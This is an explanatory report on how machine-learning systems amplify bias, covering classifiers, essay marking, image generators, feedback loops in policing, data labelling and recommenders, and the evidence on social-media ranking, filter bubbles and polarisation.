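Amplification was high in small models, lower in medium-sized ones and higher again in large ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn only easy clues, such as inversion, while a large one can learn the real features of each class and then add inversion to become more confident. Accuracy kept rising as the models got larger, so a developer who chooses the most accurate model may not get the one that amplifies least. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small, also had different best values for the two goals, 0.00019 for accuracy and 0.00052 for limiting amplification.

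As the amount of training data grew, amplification first rose and then fell. Models trained on very little data amplified less, probably because they memorised chance details of their few examples and never learned the skew. A developer who moves from a tiny dataset to a moderate one could therefore see accuracy improve but amplification get worse.

Changes during training help explain these results. The models learned to detect inversion first because that was the quickest way to reduce the loss. Amplification was therefore highest early on, when they did very well on pictures that fitted the pattern and badly on those that broke it. As training went on, they learned to recognise the objects and amplification fell, before rising slightly near the end.

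Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping class and group, training models to detect inversion while the object in the picture defined the group. Early in training, these models showed a weaker link between class and group than the data did. The researchers also blended two photographs, one that determined the class and one that determined the group, and varied which was more visible. When the group was hard to see, the models weakened the skew. Amplification began to rise once the group photograph became the more visible of the two.

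This result is the most useful in the study because it suggests where to look for amplified bias. In hiring, for example, a name on a résumé gives a model an easy clue to the applicant's group, while ability is hard to judge. But the experiments covered only two classes, two artificial groups and small images, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in hiring software. Developers also have little control over how hard a task is, and measuring how easily a model can recognise sex or race may mean building a system that recognises them.

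### English learners and the top score

*BRIDGE the Gap* tested automated marking on real pupils' answers to five questions in a California science test for pupils of about 13 or 14. Human graders gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and few of those earned the top score. To imitate a small school dataset, the researchers trained a language model for each question on 1% of the available training answers.

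The human grades already showed a gap between English learners and other pupils in the share of top scores. The models' grades widened that gap on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. These figures are not directly comparable with Wang and Russakovsky's, because this study measures how much the whole gap grew, which is twice the average change per group.

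The researchers split the amplification into two kinds of error. Within a group, the share of pupils the model gives a top score equals the share the graders gave one, plus the false positives, minus the false negatives. Subtracting one group from the other gives

Amplification = (FP of others − FP of learners) + (FN of learners − FN of others)

where FP and FN are shares of all the pupils in the group. Suppose graders give the top score to 20% of other pupils and 4% of English learners. A model wrongly awards it to 4% of other pupils and 1% of learners, and wrongly withholds it from 3% and 2%. The predicted rates are then 21% and 3%, so the gap grows from 16 points to 18. In the formula, that is (4 − 1) + (2 − 3) = 2.

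*BRIDGE the Gap* predicts that both brackets will be positive when few English learners have top scores, but the example shows that the second need not be. The model fails to give the top score to half the English learners who earned it, compared with only 15% of the other pupils who earned it. Because so few English learners earned the top score, the missing scores affect only a small share of all English learners. A modest amplification figure can therefore hide a serious problem for the strongest English learners.

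A shortage of top-scoring answers by English learners is a plausible cause of the amplification, but the evidence is mixed. Adding 20 genuine ones lowered the average amplification on four questions and raised it slightly on the fifth. The results also varied a good deal between training runs, and they came from training on 1% of the data, so they are weak evidence about a marking system that uses all of it.

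### A theory of unequal errors

Experiments cover only the settings researchers have tried. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what should happen in a simplified kind of model. They use "amplification" in a different sense, to mean that the gap between two groups' errors is wider when one model is trained on both groups than when a separate model is trained on each.

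In the paper's setting, each person has a list of numerical features, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of these plus random noise. The two groups can differ in size, in how much their features vary, in the correct weights and in the amount of noise. The model first forms random combinations of the features, and the number of combinations determines its size. It then learns a weight for each combination by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

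Let R₁ and R₂ be the two groups' average squared errors on new cases. The theory compares two gaps:

EDD = |R₂ − R₁| with a separate model for each group

ODD = |R₂ − R₁| with one shared model

ADD = ODD / EDD

A shared model amplifies bias when ADD is greater than 1. Suppose separate models have errors of 4 for one group and 6 for the other, and a shared model has errors of 3 and 5.5. The gap grows from 2 to 2.5, so ADD is 1.25, even though both groups have lower errors. If the shared model had an error of 8 for both groups, ADD would be 0, but both would have higher errors than with separate models. ADD measures inequality between the groups, so it needs to be read alongside the errors themselves.

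The main result is that a model shared across groups can amplify bias even when the groups are the same size and the data contains no misleading correlations. Simulations closely matched the predictions.

Model size matters most around the point where the model has as many adjustable parameters as training examples. The shared model generally widened the gap when it had more parameters than examples, and generally narrowed it when it had fewer. In models with more parameters than examples, longer training or a weaker penalty widened the gap further. The largest amplification occurred in large models when the number of features was also close to the number of examples. Very early in training, or with a very strong penalty, ADD was close to 1 for models of any size.

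This could be true even though Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification early in training, which seems to contradict it. They measured how far predictions exaggerated a link between group and class, while the theory concerns gaps in error, and one could grow as the other shrinks. Both studies support checking a model at several points in training, since the last version may not be the least biased.

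Subramonian and colleagues also trained neural networks on pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green, after corrupting 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. When each colour had its own model, the green one did much worse. A shared model did about equally well on both colours, because it learned rules from the cleaner red examples that also worked for green. Pooling groups can thus reduce inequality when the same rules apply to both and one group's records are poor.

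In other simulations, where some features varied only in the smaller group, errors for that group could stay higher no matter how large the model became. The mathematics assumes bell-shaped data and a model that can only add up weighted features. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that such a model often cannot reproduce even one unit of an ordinary neural network, so the theory is more useful for identifying possible effects than for predicting their size.

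### Image generators

An image generator has no correct answer to match when somebody asks for "an engineer", so researchers must choose what to compare its pictures with. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much this choice matters by measuring how strongly occupations influenced whether FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, filled in "he" or "she". The same outputs gave an amplification of 0.137 compared with an even split, 0.037 compared with English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 compared with US employment figures.

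*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared generated images with employment figures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, made 100 pictures of faces for each of ten occupations. An automatic classifier then compared each picture with an average face for each sex and for each of three racial categories. It classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the US workforce were white. It classed all the generated flight attendants as women, who were a slight majority of real flight attendants.

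These figures show that the pictures exaggerate differences in the workforce, but not that training caused the exaggeration. The photographs on the internet may already have been more skewed than the workforce. In one case, the generator reversed a real difference instead of enlarging it. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but the generator made most cooks non-white and most chefs white. Bianchi and colleagues link this to the higher pay and prestige of chefs.

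Stable Diffusion's training data is public, which allowed Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, to make the other comparison. For 62 occupations, they searched the training captions for the name of the job and estimated the share of women in the matching pictures. They then generated 500 pictures for each job with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If T is the percentage of women in the training pictures and G the percentage in the generated ones, amplification is

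|G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" and 10% of the generated ones, so the gap from an even split grew by 15 points, from 25 to 40. But the training captions often mentioned the person's sex, and the prompts did not. Women were 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions mentioned sex and 10% in the rest, the same share as in the generated pictures.

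People tend to mention what they find unusual. Captions stated the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Pictures whose captions don't mention sex therefore show a smaller share of women than the whole collection, and a prompt that doesn't mention sex leads the generator towards those pictures. Other mismatches between captions and prompts had a similar effect. For example, "president" in a caption might mean the head of a company or a basketball team, but the generator usually drew a national leader.

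Seshadri and colleagues removed these differences step by step. The table gives the average amplification across occupations for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion.

| Training pictures compared | Prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All with the job in the caption | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention sex | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
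| Both restrictions | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| All with the job in the caption | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

Better matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The figure in the last row is low partly because more than half the captions state the person's sex, and the generator nearly always produces the sex stated. For captions that don't state it, the figure was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. With both restrictions in place, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of".

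Developers need to know whether training or the prompt is responsible for the skew, even though it makes no difference to a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men in ten. If the model had enlarged the skew, developers would need to change the training method. Since much of the gap comes from the captions, Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to resemble what users type. Their study covers one family of generators from 2022 and only the sexes of people in various jobs, so it does not settle how far the explanation extends to race or to newer systems.

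Captions can't explain amplification in generators that work without prompts. In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained an older type of generator on 17,245 photographs of American engineering professors. One network generates faces, and a second classifies faces as real or generated. The first learns only from the second's output, so it can succeed by producing common kinds of face and few or no rare ones, a failure engineers call mode collapse.

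People who looked at samples judged that 20% of the real faces had mostly feminine features and 24% had non-white skin. In images from DCGAN, the most commonly used generator, those shares fell to 6.7% and 1.3%. ProGAN, a more advanced generator, showed no clear loss of feminine faces, but its share of non-white faces still fell to 11.3%. Both generators were trained on the same photographs, so the difference between them came from the generators and how they learned.

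## How a system's outputs become its next training data

The studies of amplification described so far measured a single round of training. But companies retrain their models, often on records that earlier versions helped to create, so a skew that one round enlarges by a few points could grow with every update. Whether it grows depends largely on how much of the new data comes from sources the model did not influence.

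### How the loop works

In the loan example, the lender approved every northerner and no southerner. A year later it has new repayment records, but only for northerners. If the share of southerners who would repay has meanwhile risen from 40% to 70%, the next model can't learn this from the records. Every record is accurate, and the missing ones are due entirely to the earlier model's rejections.

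Other loops follow the same sequence. Someone acts on a model's output, the action affects what gets recorded, and the next model learns from those records.

Sometimes acting on a system's output also changes the facts that later data record. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sentencing software that is biased against one group. Longer prison terms make it harder to return to ordinary life, so more people in that group may reoffend. The next model would then learn from accurate records of harm that the first one helped to cause. Bohdal and colleagues compare the growth of bias to compound interest. If each round multiplied the bias by 1.1, for example, ten rounds would multiply it by about 2.6. But they assume the multiplier stays above 1, and experiments suggest it often doesn't.

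### Patrols and recorded crime

Software that directs police patrols learns partly from the crimes officers discover, and officers discover crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a simplified version of such a program as an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose the urn starts with three red balls for district A and two black ones for district B, reflecting past arrests. Each day a police chief draws a ball, sends the day's patrol to that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the chief adds another ball of the same colour.

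If a patrol has a 50% chance of finding a crime in either district, the expected number of new balls on the first day is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for B. The ratio is still three to two, so on average A keeps 60% of the patrols no matter how much data is collected, even though the districts have equal crime. Individual runs vary a lot because the urn starts small, so the first few discoveries change its mix much more than later ones do. In about 31% of runs, A ends up with fewer than half the patrols.

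If the true rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Let p be A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. The next ball added will be for A with probability

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

When area A has more crime than area B, A's share of the crime that patrols record is always larger than its share of the patrols. If those records determine where patrols go next, A's share of patrols tends to keep rising. An area with 60% of the crime eventually gets almost all the patrols.

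The drift can be very slow. If the urn starts with five balls of each colour and A's rate is twice B's, then, ignoring chance variation, A gets 90% of the patrols after about 440 recorded crimes. If A's rate is only 10% higher, this takes more than 100 billion recorded crimes. A program that used only recent records, or always sent the patrol to the top-ranked district, would get there much sooner. The result for slightly different rates therefore shows a tendency, and its practical importance depends on details that the basic urn leaves out.

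Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries, so that a crime counts less often if the police were more likely to visit the district where they found it. When a patrol finds a crime in A, the chief adds a ball only with probability 1 − p, and for a crime in B only with probability p. The expected number of new balls per day is then p(1 − p)a for A and (1 − p)pb for B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so balls accumulate in the ratio of a to b, and A's share of the patrols approaches its true share of the crime.

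The correction has two drawbacks. If district A gets 90% of the patrols, the chief ignores nine out of ten crimes found there. It also works only if every district has some chance of being patrolled, so it can't fix a program that always picks the same district.

Residents also report crimes, wherever the patrol is. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. Suppose again that a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, that residents report an average of 0.6 crimes a day in A and 0.4 in B, and that each report also adds a ball. A's share of patrols then settles at about 65% instead of the correct 60%. If reports are only a fifth as common, it settles at 77%. The loop is therefore more plausible for drug possession, which victims seldom report, than for burglary.

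The urn model makes other questionable assumptions. One is that patrols neither deter crime nor push it into the next district. If patrols did deter crime, officers would find less of it in A as patrols increased, which could slow or stop the drift. Another is that the rate at which patrols find crime is the true crime rate. If officers search people more readily in A, the correction will count that difference in policing as a difference in crime.

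### Models that label new data

A similar loop can arise when a model's answers go online and a developer later collects them as training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Two-thirds of the labels say "nurse", and nothing in the pictures shows which they are. As with the unclear pictures of cooks, the most accurate rule is to label every new picture "nurse".

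Suppose a developer starts with 20,000 such pictures and adds 5,000 in each round, 4,000 labelled by the latest model and 1,000 by people. After 16 rounds, nurses make up 88% of the labels. A model that labelled two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" at random would be less accurate, but its mistakes would balance out, so the share would stay at 67%.

Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a limit on how far bias can grow. Let δ be the most that training can shift the model's bias away from that of its data. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. The model's bias then never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

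(m + k)δ / m

The drift stops because human labels keep pulling the data back toward the true share. Suppose the true share of women in a set of pictures is 70%, each round of training adds 2 points (δ) to the share in the data, and the model labels 80% of new pictures while people label the rest. The data drifts to 78% and the model to 80%, where each new batch averages 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 80% = 78% and the data no longer changes. Bohdal and colleagues' compound interest has no such limit. The limit holds only if the supply of human labels is steady, the mix of new pictures stays fixed and δ does not grow.

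The researchers tested this on three tasks, retraining a model on the growing dataset in each round. In the simplest task, the model sorted small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

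Networks that fit every training example can behave as if they chose labels at random, though this model did not choose its labels that way. If 20% of a set of hard-to-distinguish pictures have an unusual label, such a network tends to give that label to about 20% of similar new pictures. This explanation rests on a conjecture that earlier experiments support for this kind of image model.

The second task used imSitu, the collection behind the cooking result. In activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the people, they averaged 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's answers. After 16 rounds, their share reached 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and 95% when it labelled half and humans labelled the other half. The first model accounted for 20 points of the 27-point rise to 97%, and the feedback loop added the other 7. In activities with more men, women's share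 fell below 10%.

For the third task, Taori and Hashimoto had the language model GPT-2 complete passages of text, and it wrote 80% of the new examples. When GPT-2 sampled words roughly in proportion to their probability, the average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable wording, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory had predicted. Quotation marks are harmless, but they were a sign of repetitive text.

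The same experiment also measured toxic language, and the feedback loop did not increase it. A classifier rated 23% of the original text as toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first models' completions. As the loop continued, the rate stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with the search for probable wording. A feedback loop exaggerates whatever tendency a model adds, and that tendency can be to produce less of something harmful.

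Training the language model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples, cut the final number of quotation marks under the search method from 5.7 to 0.8. This supports the explanation, but longer training is not an attractive fix because it also made the model much worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of the five-word sequences it wrote came from its training data.

### Training on synthetic data

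Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested a severe form of this feedback loop, in which each model learned only from its predecessor's output. In one set of experiments, an image generator supplied the pictures and each new classifier learned from the previous one's labels. On two datasets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On one of them, the gaps between groups in rates of positive answers and errors widened by about 20 percentage points.

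In another set of experiments, the generators were also trained on each other's images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one group disappeared from the generated faces. The handwritten digits drifted towards a shape like an 8, as if the generator had overlaid all the digits. Because 8 belonged to the favoured class, that class came to dominate. The researchers found it hard to predict which group or label would dominate.

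A developer could miss this decline. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against the previous classifier's labels instead of the original ones, it appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair. Testing a hiring model against past managers' decisions has the same flaw.

Weak generators, rather than repetition, caused some of the damage. On CelebA, the classifiers were close to guessing from the start because the first generator had already distorted the mix of labels. Using real pictures for half the training data greatly slowed the decline. When the classifiers learned only from synthetic data, balancing each training batch as evenly as possible across groups and labels reduced the gaps between groups in three of the four collections. The exception was FairFace, where the generator produced too few usable faces of people who weren't white.

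*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether text has the same problem. The researchers trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on them and repeated the process five times. In one version, the model received the first 30 words or word fragments of real biographies and wrote the rest, about half of each text. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

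The researchers tested every version on real biographies. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the model picked the right profession from two options. The middle column shows a variant in which training restarted from an earlier model each time, so only the data carried over.

| Round | Completed biographies | Completed biographies, training restarted | Whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
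| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 |

In every version, the gap widened in the first round, while general knowledge, measured by a standard multiple-choice test, hardly changed. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' warning that bias can increase before a model shows obvious damage. The evidence that bias compounds steadily is weaker. With restarted training, nearly all the increase came in the first round, and later rises and falls were almost as large as that increase. With whole biographies, the gap closed again, but by then the model's knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give, so the model had probably become worse at the task for everyone.

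The model was very small and trained on unfiltered output. Commercial developers can filter synthetic text and mix it with human writing, so these figures are a poor guide to large chatbots.

### Recommenders and their own clicks

A recommender, the software that picks films, songs or posts for each user, learns largely from clicks. Users can click only on what it has shown them, so the data reflects its earlier rankings as well as their tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user chose the item with the highest value of

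interest × n^(−0.8)

where n is the item's place in the list. The weight for tenth place is about 0.16. A film that a user values at 0.9 therefore scores 0.14 in tenth place and loses to a film valued at 0.3 in first place. The click then counts as evidence that the user likes the worse film.

The researchers compared six ways of recommending items, including random choice and an ideal recommender that knew every user's tastes. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten films, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33.

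When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained at every step, users' choices kept becoming more alike, but users did not value them correspondingly more. Recommending the most popular items increased similarity the most across the whole population. The users who got the least value from the recommendations also tended to become the most like their closest match, so an average over all users would hide the people the system served worst.

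Testing a new recommender by checking whether it predicts past clicks also gives an advantage to one that resembles the old system, because the old system influenced those clicks. Chaney and colleagues report that weighting the records to offset this influence made users' choices less alike and more valuable to the users, but they explored the method only briefly.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models how recommendations can change people's tastes. In its simulation, clicking on an item usually raises or lowers a user's interest in it by a small amount δ, and ignoring it has the opposite effect. For an item where clicking raises interest, a user with an interest of 0 has a 50% chance of clicking, so the expected change is zero. At an interest of 1, the chance is 73% and the expected change is 0.73δ − 0.27δ = 0.46δ. At −1, the expected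 change is −0.46δ. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to become strong ones.

The simulated recommender showed five items at a time from a pool of 100. With four of the five methods tested, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth method, which recommended items at random, also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly narrowed them faster than two that had to learn from clicks. Adding small random errors to its knowledge sped up the narrowing, because the errors led it to items with stronger reinforcement, while larger errors slowed the narrowing down. A steady supply of new items stopped interests from drifting only with methods that kept trying unfamiliar items.

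These results depend on the assumption that exposure strengthens existing likes and dislikes. In a simpler version of the mathematics, Jiang and colleagues show that interest settles at a stable level if strong interest tends to weaken with repeated exposure, as it might when people get bored. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticizes the model for treating users and items as independent, a limitation Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Many real recommenders instead use one person's clicks to choose items for similar people.

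### People who learn from a biased model

People who learn a bias from one model can carry it to the next. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

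The researchers trained an image model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The bias seems to have grown because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers used correct labels but changed 3% of them to "sad", the model's bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "sad", the model called every set sad because that was the more common label.

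A new group of participants then worked with the biased model. They judged each set, saw the model's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the model's answer differed. More importantly, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for that set, shifted toward "more sad". They had chosen it 49.9% of the time before working with the model, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last.

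Other participants went through the same steps with people in place of the model. Those who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. People who then worked with these learners' answers did not become more biased. Participants who thought the model was a person did become more biased, but less so than those who knew it was a model. Glickman and Sharot also report that working with an accurate model improved people's judgement.

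Judging faces for half a second is an unusual task with few other clues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a recruiter reading a résumé. Participants did learn the model's bias, but a further increase in the next model is a prediction, because the researchers did not train another model on the second group's answers.

### Evidence from systems in use

Model outputs enter the records that later models may learn from. Wyllie and colleagues cite unrealistic AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks that dominated image search results. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began adding a hidden mark to the company's machine translations because they worried that the translation system would train on its own output. This precaution does not show that the translations had become worse.

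Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the film-recommendation site MovieLens, which found that the films the site recommended and the films users engaged with both became less varied over time. The data came from real use, but people's tastes may also narrow without a recommender. Evidence on news feeds is mixed, as the next section explains.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes a feedback loop in hiring, in which biased advice changes people's decisions and the results make the next model more biased. In the experiment it cites, participants followed biased recommendations, which is evidence for the first step but not the second.

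None of these studies follows a deployed system from a biased output, through the records it affects, to a more biased successor. The evidence for the policing and recommender loops comes from mathematics and simulation. Taori and Hashimoto, Wyllie and colleagues, and Proskurina and colleagues retrained real models, but in loops they had set up themselves. To trace a loop in a deployed system, researchers would need a company's successive training sets and a record of which entries its system had influenced. Chaney and colleagues urge companies to at least log which recommender was running when they record users' behavior, which would make it easier to separate users' preferences from the recommender's influence.

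## Social-media feeds, filter bubbles and polarisation

Social-media feeds are recommenders too, and researchers have tested them on thousands of real users instead of simulated ones. The experiments provide good evidence that ranking posts by the reactions they provoke brings angrier and more partisan posts to the top. The evidence is much weaker that feeds isolate people from opposing views, or that they have made people on the left and right dislike each other more. Almost all of this research comes from the United States.

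### How a feed ranks posts

A social-media app has far more posts than anyone can read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how a typical platform narrows them down. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for the user and ranks them, with advertisements in between. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants people to keep using the app, but that goal is too general to determine which of two posts a program should show first. Engineers therefore rank posts by expected engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.

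A model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that the user will respond to each candidate in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The ranker multiplies each predicted chance p by a weight w, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total:

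score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The model learns the chances from data, but the company's employees choose the weights.

Leaked documents revealed Facebook's weights. From 2017 its ranker counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook later cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. The table applies these weights to two invented posts.

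| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Score if a reaction counts as 1 like | Score if it counts as 5 likes | Score with the later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photograph | 20% | 1% ("love") | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Furious political post | 4% | 6% ("angry") | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The user is about twice as likely to respond to the photograph, but the political post ranks first once a reaction counts for more than 3.2 likes. The predictions are the same in every column, so only the weights change the order.

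Softpedia reported that Facebook had announced it would count reactions slightly more than likes, because they were a stronger sign that people wanted to see that type of post. According to Canal Meio, a Facebook employee asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. In 2018 Facebook also began to favour long comments and reshares. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that people then saw more from friends and family, but also a surge of divisive posts.

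According to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Facebook gave all five new emojis the same extra weight, so a post that people loved gained as much as one that enraged them. People often retell the story as if Facebook had singled out anger. The documents show that the company rewarded strong reactions of any kind, which is less sinister but could still push infuriating posts up the feed.

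### What engagement fails to measure

A reply accurately records that somebody responded to a post, but not whether they were delighted or disgusted, or would rather not have seen it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has acknowledged that people can use reactions to show dislike, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The ranker in the example counts either response as a reason to show more posts like it.

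Milli and colleagues measured the gap between what people respond to and what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

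They rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores usually vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. A company that judged its ranking by time spent would therefore have overestimated how well it served users' political interests.

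Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, made a similar comparison on X (formerly Twitter). They asked 715 Americans how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They compared the two rankings using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The average was −0.15 for the subset of these posts that X's algorithm promoted.

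Replies may explain part of this gap. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but Epstein and colleagues cite the company's published code, which weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.135, compared with 0.10 for a post with a 10% chance of a like. Replying to posts that conflict with their values could therefore bring users more of them. The explanation is plausible but rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and the researchers say it still needs an experimental test.

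### The filter-bubble claim

In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the American activist Eli Pariser argued that search engines and social networks were learning what each person liked and quietly removing the rest, so people would see fewer facts and opinions that challenged them. Later critics added that feeds promote hostility, and that one or both of these effects have made the public more polarised.

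Any one of these claims can be true without the others, though they are often treated as one. A feed that showed a Democrat the most infuriating Republican posts of the day would be the opposite of a filter bubble, but it might polarise her more than a feed full of Democrats. Someone whose like-minded friends post mainly about gardening would be in a bubble but might not become more polarised.

"Polarised" also has two meanings. People can move further apart on policy, or they can come to dislike the other side more, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Most of the experiments measured both, and the results sometimes differ.

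### What people see

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest measurement of exposure, using data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in mid-2020. A Facebook program estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and scored pages and groups by their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources, 14.7% from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources near the middle. About one in five users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and a slightly larger share got less than a quarter. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

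So most people's feeds favour their own political side without shutting out the other. But this doesn't show that the ranking caused the imbalance, since people tend to befriend and follow others like themselves. Milli and colleagues cite two Facebook studies, led by Eytan Bakshy in 2015 and Sandra González-Bailón in 2023, to support the view that users' own preference for agreeable political content is a key factor. Nyhan and colleagues point out that Bakshy's study covered only the small minority of users who described themselves on Facebook as liberal or conservative.

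During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and others compared ranked Facebook feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first, which gives a better idea of what the ranking adds. The ranked feeds contained a larger share of posts from like-minded sources, according to the summary in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025). That supports Pariser's claim, although the ranking added to an existing lean.

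On X, the ranking algorithm made Democrats' feeds more politically mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in their chronological and ranked feeds in the summer of 2023. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm shifted both groups' feeds towards conservative posts, which is a political skew rather than a filter bubble.

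All these comparisons take the list of accounts a person follows as given, but the platform may have partly shaped that list. Solomon Messing, a political scientist at New York University, accepts that ranking has limited effects on how much partisan content people see, but warns that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the networks that ranking draws on. Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of a similar process. After some users of the chronological feed had spent seven weeks on the ranked one, a chronological feed of the accounts they followed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. A study that treated followed accounts as purely the users' choice would miss this effect.

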